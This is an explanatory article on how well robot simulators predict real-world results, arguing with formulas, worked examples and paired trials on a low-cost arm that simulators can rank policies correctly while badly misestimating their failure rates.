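# Policy-ranking agreement and failure-probability agreement between robot simulation and reality

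## Testing robots in simulation: choosing a policy and estimating how often it fails

Robot simulation uses a computer model of a robot and its surroundings in place of the physical ones. Engineers train robots in simulators and increasingly test them there too, since simulated attempts cost little and can't damage anything. How well the results carry over to physical robots depends on what is being measured. A simulator can rank several robot programs correctly from best to worst and still be wrong about how often each one fails.

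The program under test is called a policy. It is usually a trained neural network that chooses the robot's actions from its observations. For example, *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) uses a small 3D-printed arm at a table, with parts that cost roughly $120 to $150, and the task is to place each object in a plastic bin. The policy receives images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, along with the arm's joint positions, and acts thirty times a second. A policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs actions is a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

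A rollout is one attempt at the task. If the object is a mug, the rollout succeeds if the mug ends up in the bin within the time limit, and otherwise it fails. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) similarly defines failure as not completing the task in the time allowed, so a robot that freezes counts the same as a robot that drops the mug. The success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. In Hickok's physical trials, which covered other tabletop tasks as well as the bin, one learned policy succeeded in 24 of 45 rollouts, or 53%. The failure probability is the share of rollouts that would fail if the trials went on indefinitely. The 45 rollouts give an estimate of 47%, with a large margin of error.

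Both quantities depend on the test conditions as well as the policy. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) defines evaluating a policy as estimating the probability that it completes a task, averaged over different starting positions of the robot and the objects. The same policy may have a quite different failure probability if a mug is at the edge of the table or the lights are dimmed.

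A physics simulator, one of the two main kinds of simulator, holds a geometric model of the arm, table, mug and bin, with numbers for properties such as mass and friction, and computes how they move over each small step of time. Hickok's simulator takes 240 steps a second and renders the images that the policy would see. The simulator tracks every object's position, so a hand-written rule can score the rollout. In the bin task, a rollout succeeds if the centre of the mug stays inside the bin's outline for five seconds without the arm touching the mug, and the bin moves no more than half an inch. The simulated success rate depends on this scoring rule as well as on the physics, and such rules can be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) describes a benchmark task in which the robot must shake a bottle, but the rule records a success once the robot has lifted the bottle three centimetres.

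A learned video simulator, often called a world model, predicts what the robot's cameras would see after each action. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team trained the video generator Veo 2 further on robot data. The resulting model takes a current camera image and a sequence of future robot poses, and generates the images that would follow. The policy chooses its next actions from these images, and the model then generates further images from those actions. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compares this loop to real-world interaction. The Gemini team had people watch the eight-second rollouts and mark each one a success or a failure.

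No simulator copies the world exactly. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between one policy's results in each. A simulator with the wrong friction may still show a small performance gap for a policy that grips mugs firmly. Researchers measure the performance gap with paired trials, running the same policies on matched tasks from matched starting conditions in simulation and on the robot. There is ranking agreement if the policies have the same order of success in both. Rate agreement is stricter, because a given policy's success rate, and therefore its failure probability, must be the same in simulation and on the robot.

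### Why physical trials are scarce

The simulator's estimate is needed mainly because physical rollouts take so much human labour. Someone has to watch the robot, put the mug back on the table after each attempt, and record the outcome. Zhou and colleagues report that evaluating OpenVLA, a widely used VLA, against its competitors took more than 2,500 rollouts on four robot set-ups at three institutions, and over 100 hours of human labour. These figures cover only the published results, not the tests that its developers ran along the way.

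More recently, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026), in *ScaleEvals*, measured 14.8 rollouts an hour for manual testing, with four hours of active human work per hundred rollouts. At that rate, if a policy fails to bin the mug once in a thousand attempts, observing one failure takes on average about 68 hours of robot time and 40 hours of human work. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, ran 30,000 simulated pick-and-place attempts in under 14 hours on one workstation. The same number of physical attempts at the manual rate would take about twelve weeks of continuous robot time.

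Automation eases the problem somewhat. Zhou and colleagues trained one model to judge success and another policy to reset the scene, and reached about 500 rollouts a day with around three human interventions, though for five tasks in purpose-built cells. Sandhu and colleagues eliminated resets by starting each rollout in whatever state the last one left behind, which raises the pace to 23 rollouts an hour and cuts the human work to five minutes per hundred. But nobody then controls the starting conditions, and a failure probability is only meaningful for stated conditions. Hardware also changes during a long test. Hickok mentions reports from a robot farm of a misaligned camera and objects that wore down during the evaluation.

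People would particularly like to know how likely a policy is to leave broken glass on the floor or put plastic on a hot stove, but the Gemini team points out that staging such scenes can endanger the robot, its surroundings and people. The team says hardware evaluation is often infeasible for safety tests like these.

The evidence therefore includes more simulated trials than real ones. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), a large comparison by the standards of the field, used 20 simulated rollouts and five real ones for each combination of policy, task and type of disturbance. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) treats 100 trials as a strict limit for a real robot and looks for ways to use them well.

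### Choosing a policy and clearing a policy

A developer deciding which of three versions of the mug policy to keep working on only needs to know how they rank. If the simulator gives them success rates of 60, 50 and 40% and the true rates are 90, 80 and 70%, the developer still picks the right version, although each estimate is 30 points too low. Even a wrong order may do little harm, because two policies that change places often perform similarly in reality. *Critical Interval MSE* (2026) makes the general point that selecting a model often doesn't require predicting its value exactly.

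Clearing a policy means deciding whether it fails rarely enough to be used in a kitchen, which is a different problem from choosing the best policy. There may be only one candidate, and its estimated failure rate has to be compared with a threshold. In the example above, that estimate is badly off, because the simulator shows the best version failing four times in ten when it really fails once in ten. The reverse error is worse. A simulator that shows one failure in ten for a policy that really fails four times in ten would lead people to clear a policy that nobody should use, and this could happen even if the simulator ranked every policy correctly.

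The top-ranked policy can still fail often. Of the five generalist policies that Sandhu and colleagues compared, DreamZero came first both in their automated ranking and in a separate set of manual trials, yet it completed only 31.6% of its tasks in the manual trials. The ranking would help a laboratory choose the strongest starting point, but a household would also need to know that the policy failed about two times in three.

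Kim's *ROBOGATE* sets explicit criteria for clearing a policy. The policy must grasp successfully in at least 92% of simulated attempts, drop the object in no more than 3%, and never collide with anything it should leave alone; two further limits concern speed and missed grasps. Separate limits make sense because some failures are worse than others. Dropping a mug and breaking it is worse than running out of time and leaving it on the table. Aljalbout and colleagues similarly observe that two policies with equal success rates may differ in robustness and that some of their failures can be critical. But Kim's criteria are applied in simulation, so the 3% limit on drops protects a real kitchen only to the extent that the simulated drop rate resembles the real one.

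For most of their short history, learned robot policies seldom left the laboratory, so clearing them for deployment was not a pressing concern. That is beginning to change. Start-ups have begun testing humanoid robots for home use, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*, although experts expect wider adoption to take years.

### How order became the standard

Researchers in robot navigation developed the practice of judging a simulator by whether its comparisons between methods hold on real robots. The 2019 Habitat Challenge, a navigation contest, took place entirely in a simulator of indoor spaces. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) asked whether a method that won the contest would also win on a real robot. They proposed judging simulators primarily by how well they predict which method wins in reality, ahead of their visual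 or physical realism.

They placed cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D, and tested nine navigation policies in both the room and its scanned copy. Each policy had to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point and stop within 20 centimetres of it. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, for a total of 405 physical runs. These runs took six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total, and safety guidelines required a person to monitor them. The simulated runs took less than a minute in total.

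They summarised the outcome with the Sim2Real Correlation Coefficient, which is the Pearson correlation, r, between the policies' simulated and real scores, with one pair of scores per policy. It ranges from -1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, whatever its slope and height.

With the settings of the 2019 challenge, the coefficient for success was 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, while their real success rates varied widely. A second score, which gives more credit for shorter paths, had a higher coefficient of 0.603, but 9 of the 36 pairs of policies still ranked in the opposite order in reality. Much of the disagreement arose because the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them instead of stopping, and policies trained in the simulator had learned to use this to cut corners. The physical robot had bump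 sensors that stopped it on contact.

Kadian and colleagues then tuned the simulator. They tested it with sliding on and off, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination with the highest correlation. The coefficient for success rose to 0.844 and the one for path-weighted success to 0.875, and the number of reversed pairs fell from nine to five. This was a large improvement, but the team chose the best of 22 settings using the same nine policies and physical trials that supplied the final coefficients, so the result does not show how well the tuned simulator would have ranked a tenth policy. The chosen setting also had no movement error, although real robots do not move precisely. Kadian and colleagues suspected that their model of that error was inaccurate.

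Most policies also had nearly the same path-weighted score in the tuned simulator as in the room, and the largest gap was 0.37 simulated against 0.53 real. However, the tuning rewarded a high correlation coefficient rather than close scores, and the coefficient would have been identical if every simulated score had been 0.2 lower.

Five years later, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to manipulation. Their paper, *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two common robot set-ups for testing policies trained on real data. They wanted a strong correlation in relative performance, so that a policy that beats another on the robot also beats it in the simulator. This would give researchers a quick signal on whether a change to a policy has helped. They did not intend SIMPLER to replace physical evaluation,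 and wrote that their main goal was "*not* to obtain a 1:1 reproduction" of how a policy behaves in reality.

An exact copy of a real scene requires the shape, weight, friction and surface of every object in it. Li and colleagues reasonably argued that a simulator need only be realistic enough for comparisons between policies to hold. They considered Pearson r too demanding in one respect, since it penalises a simulator whose scores do not follow a straight line, even if it orders the policies correctly. They added the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which counts only misordered pairs and weights each by the real difference between the two policies. They reported strong agreement on their own set-ups, and papers on later simulators used both measures.

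Later work applies the same reasoning beyond that particular simulator. *A Practical Recipe* (2026) calls model selection "fundamentally a relative decision", and Hickok writes that a simulated benchmark is useful only if its rankings hold on hardware. Some researchers have asked for more than reliable rankings. In *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) list the difference between simulated and real success rates as a separate measure from MMRV. They also propose estimating the probability that a policy's real success rate exceeds a chosen threshold, given its simulated success rate. This estimate would help decide whether to clear a policy, but they left measuring it to future experiments.

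Paired trials from 2026 show that a simulator can rank policies correctly and still misestimate how often they fail. Hickok's simulator ranked five policies in the same order as trials on the physical arm, but overestimated the success rate of each by 9 to 31 percentage points. With errors of that size, a simulated failure rate of 10% could correspond to a real rate of 19 to 41%. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator also ranked three policies correctly on both tasks tested, but mostly underestimated their success, by 7 to 14 points. Simulated and real scores can also agree closely. In *Genie Sim Benchmark* (2026), they differ by a tenth or less for most of the 22 pairings of robot and task.

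## What ranking metrics measure and what they leave undetermined

Researchers usually condense the results of paired trials into one or two numbers. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes from videos of real ones and ran five kinds of policy on seven tasks. They summarised the match with a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.018. Both indicate strong agreement about which policies are better, but readers cannot infer from them how often any policy fails, or even whether the simulator makes the policies look better or worse than they are.

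### The formulas

Each policy i, from 1 to N, has a real success rate Rᵢ and a simulated success rate Sᵢ, so its failure probabilities are 1 − Rᵢ in reality and 1 − Sᵢ in simulation. The formulas treat these rates as exact, although in practice each is estimated from a limited number of trials.

The Pearson correlation compares how far each policy is from the average in simulation with how far it is from the average in reality:

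r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

Here S̄ and R̄ are the average simulated and real rates, and Σ sums over all policies. The numerator is large when policies that do better than average in simulation also do better than average on the robot. The denominator scales the result to lie between -1 and 1.

The Spearman rank correlation is the same calculation on ranks, with 1 for the best policy, 2 for the next and so on. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

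Spearman = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (N³ − N)

where dᵢ is the difference between policy i's simulated rank and its real one.

Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of policies that the simulator puts in the right order. Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026), in *YUBI-Real2Sim*, count a pair as correct if

(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) × (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) > 0

which holds only when both differences have the same sign. A tie in simulation therefore counts as an error. They leave out pairs that tie in reality, since there is no right order to recover.

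MMRV, which Li and colleagues introduced with SIMPLER, also takes account of how much each ranking error matters. The violation for policies i and j is the real gap |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if simulation and reality disagree on whether i is worse than j, and 0 otherwise. Then

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j)

For each policy, the metric takes the largest gap in real-world performance between it and any policy that the simulator misorders it with, then averages these gaps over all policies. If the simulator gives the same score to two policies whose real-world performance differs, the violation counts only for the worse one.

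The remaining two measures are simpler:

mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ|Sᵢ − Rᵢ|

bias = (1/N) Σ(Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

A positive bias means the simulator overestimates success on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias, so a simulator that is 20 points too high for one policy and 20 points too low for another has a bias of 0 and a mean absolute error of 0.20. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which tested surgical robot policies in a learned video simulator, reported the bias next to r and MMRV. For a single task, Yang and colleagues propose the squared difference, which gives large errors more weight.

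Of the measures here, only mean absolute error and bias compare a policy's simulated success rate with its real success rate. They apply equally to failure probabilities, because overstating success by 10 points means understating failure by 10 points.

### Why SIMPLER added MMRV to Pearson r

Li and colleagues objected to using r alone because it penalises a correct ranking if the scores don't follow a straight line, and because it depends on how widely the policies differ. When all the policies perform about equally well on the robot, small differences in their measured rates can change r drastically, and these differences are often noise.

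Spearman correlation deals with the first objection, but *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also points out that it ignores the real margin between misranked policies. Swapping two neighbouring policies with real success rates of 0.50 and 0.52 hardly matters, while swapping neighbours at 0.20 and 0.80 would be a serious mistake, yet Spearman treats both swaps alike. MMRV weights them by 0.02 and 0.60.

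This makes MMRV a good measure of how misleading a ranking is. However, it can never exceed the largest gap in real success rate between any two of the policies, so policies with nearly equal real success rates will get a low MMRV in any order, including when they all fail very rarely.

### Four policies and two simulators

Suppose four policies succeed on the robot at rates of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and two simulators estimate these rates as follows.

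| Policy | Real success | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

Simulator 1 puts B ahead of A and gets every other pair right. A and B are each off by one rank, so Σdᵢ² is 2 and Spearman is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Their real rates differ by 0.10, so each contributes 0.10 to MMRV. The other two policies contribute nothing, so MMRV is 0.20/4 = 0.05. The four errors are 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, and their average is 0.11.

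Simulator 2 ranks the policies in the right order, and its scores lie exactly on the line S = 0.9 + 0.1R, but its failure rates are all a tenth of the real ones. Policy A fails in 1% of attempts in the simulator and 10% in reality, and policy D fails in 6% in the simulator and 60% in reality.

| Measure | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson r | 0.96 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.8 | 1 |
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
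| MMRV | 0.05 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Bias | -0.11 | +0.29 |

Simulator 2 is better for choosing a policy. It ranks A first, whereas Simulator 1 ranks B first, and B's success rate on the robot is 10 percentage points lower than A's. Simulator 2 is much worse for checking whether a policy meets a required success rate. If the requirement were at least 92%, the figure that Kim's *ROBOGATE* uses for grasps, Simulator 2 would pass all four policies, although none of them reaches 92% on the robot. Simulator 1 would correctly reject all four.

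Comparisons with real trials can also show good ranking agreement alongside large errors in success rates. Nishizawa and colleagues compared two policies in each of nine combinations of scene and task, with 20 real and 80 simulated rollouts per policy. The simulator ranked the two policies in the same order as the real trials in eight of the nine combinations, but its mean absolute error in success rate was 31.4 percentage points. They write about these two measures that "neither substitutes for the other". In the remaining combination, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, and the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%. MMRV for this pair would be only 0.05 because the real success rates differed by 5 points, even though the simulator overestimated the second policy's success rate by almost 39 points.

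### Changes that the metrics cannot detect

Simulator 2 is an example of a general result. Replacing every simulated score Sᵢ with g(Sᵢ), where g is any strictly increasing function, does not change Spearman, pairwise accuracy or MMRV, because the order of the simulated scores stays the same. Spearman depends on the simulated scores only through their ranks, and pairwise accuracy only through the sign of each difference. MMRV uses them only to decide which pairs are in the wrong order, since the gaps it averages are between real scores.

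Pearson r is sensitive to more kinds of distortion, but it doesn't change if g is a straight line with a positive slope. Replacing each Sᵢ with a + bSᵢ, where b > 0, multiplies every deviation from the simulated mean by b. The numerator and denominator of r are then both multiplied by b, which cancels.

Even perfect scores on these metrics therefore do not limit how far a simulator can understate failure. Dividing Simulator 2's failure rates by another hundred would give 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06%. The simulator would keep its perfect scores for r, Spearman, pairwise accuracy and MMRV, although Policy D's real failure rate is 60%, not 0.06%. A simulator could also get perfect scores while exaggerating failure. If it reported a tenth of each policy's real success rate, all four policies would appear to fail more than 90% of the time.

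A reliable ranking does constrain failure rates once some of the policies have been tested in physical trials. A new policy that ranks between B and C should have a real success rate between 0.60 and 0.80, as long as the ranking holds for it too. If the new policy ranks above A, the ranking implies only that it fails in between 0 and 10% of attempts. The upper limit might be useful, but it comes from A's physical trials.

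A high r allows a more precise correction. With Simulator 2, real rates for two of the policies would be enough to find the line R = 10S − 9, which then predicts the real rate from any simulated rate. But because the slope is 10, an error of one percentage point in the simulated rate becomes an error of ten points in the prediction.

When r is below 1, the policies also scatter around the best-fit line, and the line leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance in their real rates unexplained. For one set of policies, r was 0.911, so 17% of the variance is unexplained and the typical error after correction is about 41% of the standard deviation of the real rates. If that standard deviation were 20 points, the corrected estimates would typically be off by about 8 points.

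### Errors that all policies share

It helps to split the simulator's error for each policy into two parts:

Sᵢ − Rᵢ = b + uᵢ

Here b is the bias, which is the same for every policy, and uᵢ is what remains for policy i. The uᵢ add up to zero. Now subtract the equation for policy j from the one for policy i:

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) + (uᵢ − uⱼ)

The bias cancels out, so it cannot affect the order, however large it is. If policy i performs better in reality, the simulator reverses the two policies exactly when uⱼ − uᵢ > Rᵢ − Rⱼ.

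With Simulator 1, b is -0.1125, and the policy-specific parts are -0.0875 for A and 0.0625 for B. These differ by 0.15, more than the real gap of 0.10 between A and B, so the two policies swap ranks. With Simulator 2, the policy-specific parts are much larger, ranging from -0.20 for A to 0.25 for D, but the ranking stays correct because they differ by less than the real gap for every pair of policies. A ranking can therefore be correct even when the bias and the policy-specific errors are large.

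This explains why ranking is usually the easier task. If the simulated lighting makes every policy miss the mug slightly more often, the effect mostly cancels when the policies are compared. Other flaws affect some policies more than others. Li and colleagues found that the policy Octo-Base succeeded in 0% of simulated attempts with one colouring of the robot arm and 29.3% with another, while RT-1-X, another policy, was less sensitive to the change.

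The two parts are also not fully independent, because no success rate can exceed 100%. A simulator that makes the task much too easy might add 30 percentage points to a weak policy's success rate, but it can add at most 10 if the policy already succeeds 90% of the time.

### Close rates guarantee a good ranking

There is a one-way link between the two kinds of agreement. Suppose that every simulated success rate is within e of the real one. If policy i is really better than policy j by more than 2e, then

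Sᵢ ≥ Rᵢ − e > Rⱼ + e ≥ Sⱼ

and the simulator puts them in the right order. Any pair that it misorders must therefore be within 2e of each other in reality. MMRV is an average of such gaps, so it is at most 2e as well. By the same reasoning, the policy that comes first in simulation is at most 2e worse than the best one.

The limit cannot be much tighter. If two policies have real rates of 0.60 and 0.40 and simulated rates of 0.499 and 0.501, each error is 0.101, so the limit is 0.202, and MMRV is 0.20.

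The condition applies to the largest error. A small mean absolute error guarantees less, because one or two policies may account for most of it. If the mean absolute error over four policies is 0.05, the absolute errors add up to 0.20, and the simulator could misorder two policies that differ by nearly that much.

A perfect MMRV does not imply accurate failure probabilities. Simulator 2 has an MMRV of 0, but its error for D is 0.54, and by the previous argument the error could be even larger. If a developer has only one policy to clear, the ranking metrics are undefined, and the error in that policy's failure rate could be any size.

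Simulated and real rates that are close in this sense may still differ too much for the simulation to justify approving a policy. If e is 3 percentage points, a simulated failure rate of 1% is compatible with a real one of 4%.

### Correlation and agreement in medicine

Medical statisticians dealt with the same confusion forty years ago. Clinicians who wanted to replace one instrument with another often tested both on the same patients and reported the Pearson correlation as a sign of agreement. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, rejected this practice. If each patient's two readings are plotted as a point, perfect agreement requires every point to lie on the line of equality, where both instruments give the same reading. The correlation is 1 when the points lie on any rising straight line, including when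 one instrument always reads double the other.

Bland and Altman's main example compared a large and a small meter for measuring how fast a person can breathe out, using readings from 17 people. The correlation between the two meters was 0.94. The average difference was only 2.1 litres per minute, but the differences had a standard deviation of 38.8. For about 95% of people, the small meter would read between 80 litres per minute below the large one and 76 above it, a range Bland and Altman considered unacceptable for clinical use.

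They also showed that the correlation depends on who takes part. It was 0.88 for people with readings below 500 and 0.90 for those with higher readings, but 0.94 for the whole group, even though agreement was no worse within each half than overall. Similarly, for robot policies, Simulator 1 has an r of 0.87 for policies A, B and C, and adding the weak policy D raises it to 0.96 without any change to the simulator. Li and colleagues' comparison included a version of the policy RT-1 from the beginning of its training. Including such a policy is a fair test of whether the simulator gives a bad policy a low score, but it also widens the range of performance and tends to raise r.

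Bland and Altman recommended plotting the difference between the two instruments' readings against their average, and reporting the mean difference (the bias) and limits that contain about 95% of the differences. For Simulator 1, these limits would run from about -0.24 to 0.01, although four policies are too few to estimate them well. If the differences don't depend on the size of the measurement, subtracting the bias from the new instrument's readings corrects them.

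For Simulator 2, the differences grow from 0.09 for the best policy to 0.54 for the worst, so subtracting the bias of 0.29 would make A's estimate worse. Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms when differences grow in proportion to the measurement. Taking logarithms of Simulator 2's failure rates shows that each one is too low by the same factor of ten. Multiplying by ten would correct them all, but someone would have to measure that factor on the robot first.

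### Reporting ranking and error separately

A neighbouring field has long reported the two kinds of agreement separately. Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform from records of what other policies did, without running it. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, score every estimation method in three ways, by absolute error, rank correlation and regret. Regret is the performance lost by relying on the estimates:

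regret@k = (best real value among all policies) − (best real value among the k policies with the highest estimates)

Simulator 1 has a regret@1 of 0.10 because it ranks B first, although A performs better in reality. Its regret@2 is 0 because A is among its top two, and a physical test of those two would identify A as the better policy. Regret is the closest of these metrics to what a developer choosing a policy cares about.

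Fu and colleagues explain that absolute error measures how accurate the estimates are, while rank correlation and regret measure how useful they are for selecting policies. They could measure all three well because their tasks were simulated, so they could run each policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that absolute error still matters because deployment may need an absolute measure "to assess the cost and danger". *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the same three measures, but the formula it prints for rank correlation is actually Pearson r, because it uses the values instead of their ranks.

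Even for selection, a high correlation limits regret less tightly than it might seem. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) derives the largest regret possible for a simulator with a given score when a developer picks a policy separately for each task. With K policies and an MMRV of v, the regret is at most Kv/2, provided that no policies tie for the top simulated score. For Simulator 1 this limit is 4 × 0.05/2 = 0.10, which equals the loss from picking B. The corresponding limit for Pearson r is √(K(1 − r²)/2), so Simulator 1's r of 0.96 guarantees only that the regret is at most about 0.40.

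The correlation r would have to be about 0.9995 to guarantee a regret of at most five points among five policies, whereas an MMRV of 0.02 would be enough. Viola collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation and found that none was high enough to guarantee this. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a regret of 14.4 points. These figures are worst cases that include simulators nobody would build, and Viola shows that small random errors typically cause far less regret. The comparison still supports Li and colleagues' decision to add MMRV.

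When an evaluation covers several tasks, researchers sometimes pool all the combinations of policy and task into one correlation. Viola points out that a simulator could then score well just by reflecting which tasks are easy and which are hard, without distinguishing between the policies.

Calculating MMRV within each task avoids this but discards the level of success on each task, which matters for choosing one policy to use on all tasks. In one of Viola's examples, the first policy's real success rates on two tasks are 0.6 and 0, and the second policy's are 0 and 0.5. In simulation, the first policy's rates are 0.1 and 0, and the second's are 0 and 0.9. The order is right on both tasks, so MMRV is 0. But the simulated averages of 0.05 and 0.45 favour the second policy, while the real averages of 0.30 and 0.25 favour the first.

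Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of simulated and real results or, failing that, MMRV and each policy's simulated and real averages. The averages would help with selection and let anyone calculate the bias and mean absolute error of those averages.

### A theorem about more reliable rankings

Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, wanted to predict which version of a walking policy would do best on a physical humanoid. Training in simulation produces thousands of successive versions, and after a while their average scores stop rising and only fluctuate. Khor and Weng present a theorem that seems to guarantee better rankings however inaccurate the simulator is.

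Their method starts from the states that a policy visits in simulation and how often it visits each one. It then considers other ways of weighting the same states, and takes the lowest average score that any permitted weighting gives. If q(s) is the simulated frequency of state s and ρ(s) is its new weight, the permitted weightings are those for which

Σρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

so a larger k allows a more pessimistic estimate. The theorem states that, for any two policies and any k, these worst-case scores are at least as likely as the ordinary simulated scores to put the policies in their real order.

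In their proof, Khor and Weng first argue that the new weighting reduces the variance of the score. They then assume that a policy's real average differs from its average under any weighting by at most a constant C times the standard deviation under that weighting. They conclude from the smaller standard deviation that the worst-case average is closer to the real one. Finally, they use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its mean, to conclude that the difference between the two policies has the right sign more often.

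All three steps need more than the theorem states. Variance does not always fall. If the score is success or failure and a policy succeeds 90% of the time, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A weighting that lowers the success rate to 70% raises the variance to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

In the second step, a lower limit on the size of an error does not reduce the error itself. If the simulator were exactly right, its ordinary average would have no error, and the worst-case average would be further from the truth. Chebyshev's inequality has the same weakness because it gives only upper limits. It also doesn't establish that the average difference between the policies has the right sign. The theorem therefore holds only if the worst-case scores are closer to the real ones in a way that improves the ranking, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

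For scores that record only success or failure, the method cannot correct a wrong ranking. It converts a simulated failure rate of f to a worst-case rate of f + √(k × f(1 − f)), up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, this is another strictly increasing transformation, so policies keep their order, except that those at the maximum become tied. With k at 0.1, Simulator 1's failure rates of 0.30 for A and 0.25 for B become about 0.44 and 0.39, and B still ranks higher. If no failures occur in simulation, the worst-case failure rate is also zero, because the method can only reweight states that occurred in simulation.

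Any improvement has to come from graded scores, which Khor and Weng used in their experiments. They scored a Unitree G1 humanoid on features such as upright posture and smooth joint movement. For 13 versions of a policy stepping in place, the Spearman correlation between ordinary simulated scores and real ones was below 0.25, and using worst-case scores raised it to as much as 0.55. For five versions walking over foam pads and baseballs, the correlation on a stability score rose from -0.3 to as much as 0.9. On a broader performance score, the ordinary simulated ranking of these five already matched the real ranking exactly.

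The gains are encouraging, but they varied with k, and Khor and Weng offer no rule for choosing k before the physical trials. The worst-case score is also deliberately pessimistic, by an amount that depends on k, so it does not estimate how often the robot would fall, even where it improves the ranking.

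## Paired trials in physics simulators

Paired trials show the size and direction of a simulator's errors, which a ranking score does not. In most of the trials below, the simulator ranked the policies correctly. But the errors in simulated success rates ranged from almost zero to more than 60 percentage points, with some simulators overestimating success and others underestimating it.

### Five policies on a low-cost arm

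Hickok ran the same five policies, unchanged, in simulation and on a real SO-101, a small robot arm. Four are VLAs: Galaxea 0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and MolmoAct2-SO101. The fifth is an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to control the arm and Galaxea 0.5 does the grasping. The VLAs learned the tasks from demonstrations that people recorded by remote control in the simulator, so none of the five had been trained on real data from this set-up.

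The trials covered five tasks: putting one object in a bin, putting four objects in a bin, placing an object next to another, placing an object between two others, and moving an object in a given direction until it reaches the next one. Some objects had appeared in training, some were new examples of familiar types, and some belonged to new types. Each combination of task and object familiarity had three layouts, for 45 in total. Hickok reproduced each layout on the real table by projecting the outlines of the simulated objects onto the view from the overhead camera. Each policy then attempted every layout once in simulation and once on the arm.

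| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent | 84% (38 of 45) | 64% (29 of 45) | +20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% (30 of 45) | 53% (24 of 45) | +13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% (25 of 45) | 24% (11 of 45) | +31 |
| π0.5 | 49% (22 of 45) | 18% (8 of 45) | +31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% (11 of 45) | 16% (7 of 45) | +9 |

The policies are in the same order in both columns, so Spearman is 1.00 and MMRV is 0. Pearson r is 0.90. There is little evidence for the lower part of the order, since π0.5 succeeded only one more time than MolmoAct2 on the arm, and Hickok's 95% confidence interval for MMRV extends to 0.169. When Hickok gave partial credit on the four-object task, Spearman fell to 0.90.

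On average, the simulated success rates were 21 points too high. The agent failed seven times in simulation and 16 times on the arm, so a developer relying on the simulator would have expected fewer than half the actual failures. The error varies between policies, so a single correction would not fix it. Subtracting 21 points from every simulated rate would bring the agent within a point of its real rate, but GR00T and π0.5 would still be about 10 points too high and MolmoAct2 would be 12 points too low.

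The rates also depend on what counts as a failure. In both settings, the agent's time limit excludes the language model's computing time. The agent's physical rollouts took a median of 197 seconds, compared with 38 for Galaxea 0.5. A user who counted a long wait as a failure would get a higher failure rate for the agent than the one in the table.

### Passing in simulation and failing on the arm

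Because the layouts match, outcomes can be compared case by case. A case that passes in simulation but fails in reality is a false clearance. Hickok counted 57 of these, and only 10 cases that failed in simulation but succeeded on the arm. The five policies had 126 simulated successes in total, so 45% of them (57/126) were false clearances.

Of all the physical rollouts, 65% failed, compared with 45% of those where the policy had passed the same layout in simulation. A simulated pass was therefore useful evidence, but not enough to clear a robot for use. A simulated failure was much stronger evidence, since 89 of the 99 rollouts that failed in simulation also failed on the arm.

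Hickok also gives the share of layouts on which each policy had the same outcome in simulation and on the arm, so each policy's false clearances (simulated successes that failed on the arm) can be calculated. They made up 26% of the agent's simulated successes, 36% of MolmoAct2's, 37% of Galaxea's, and 68% of GR00T's and π0.5's.

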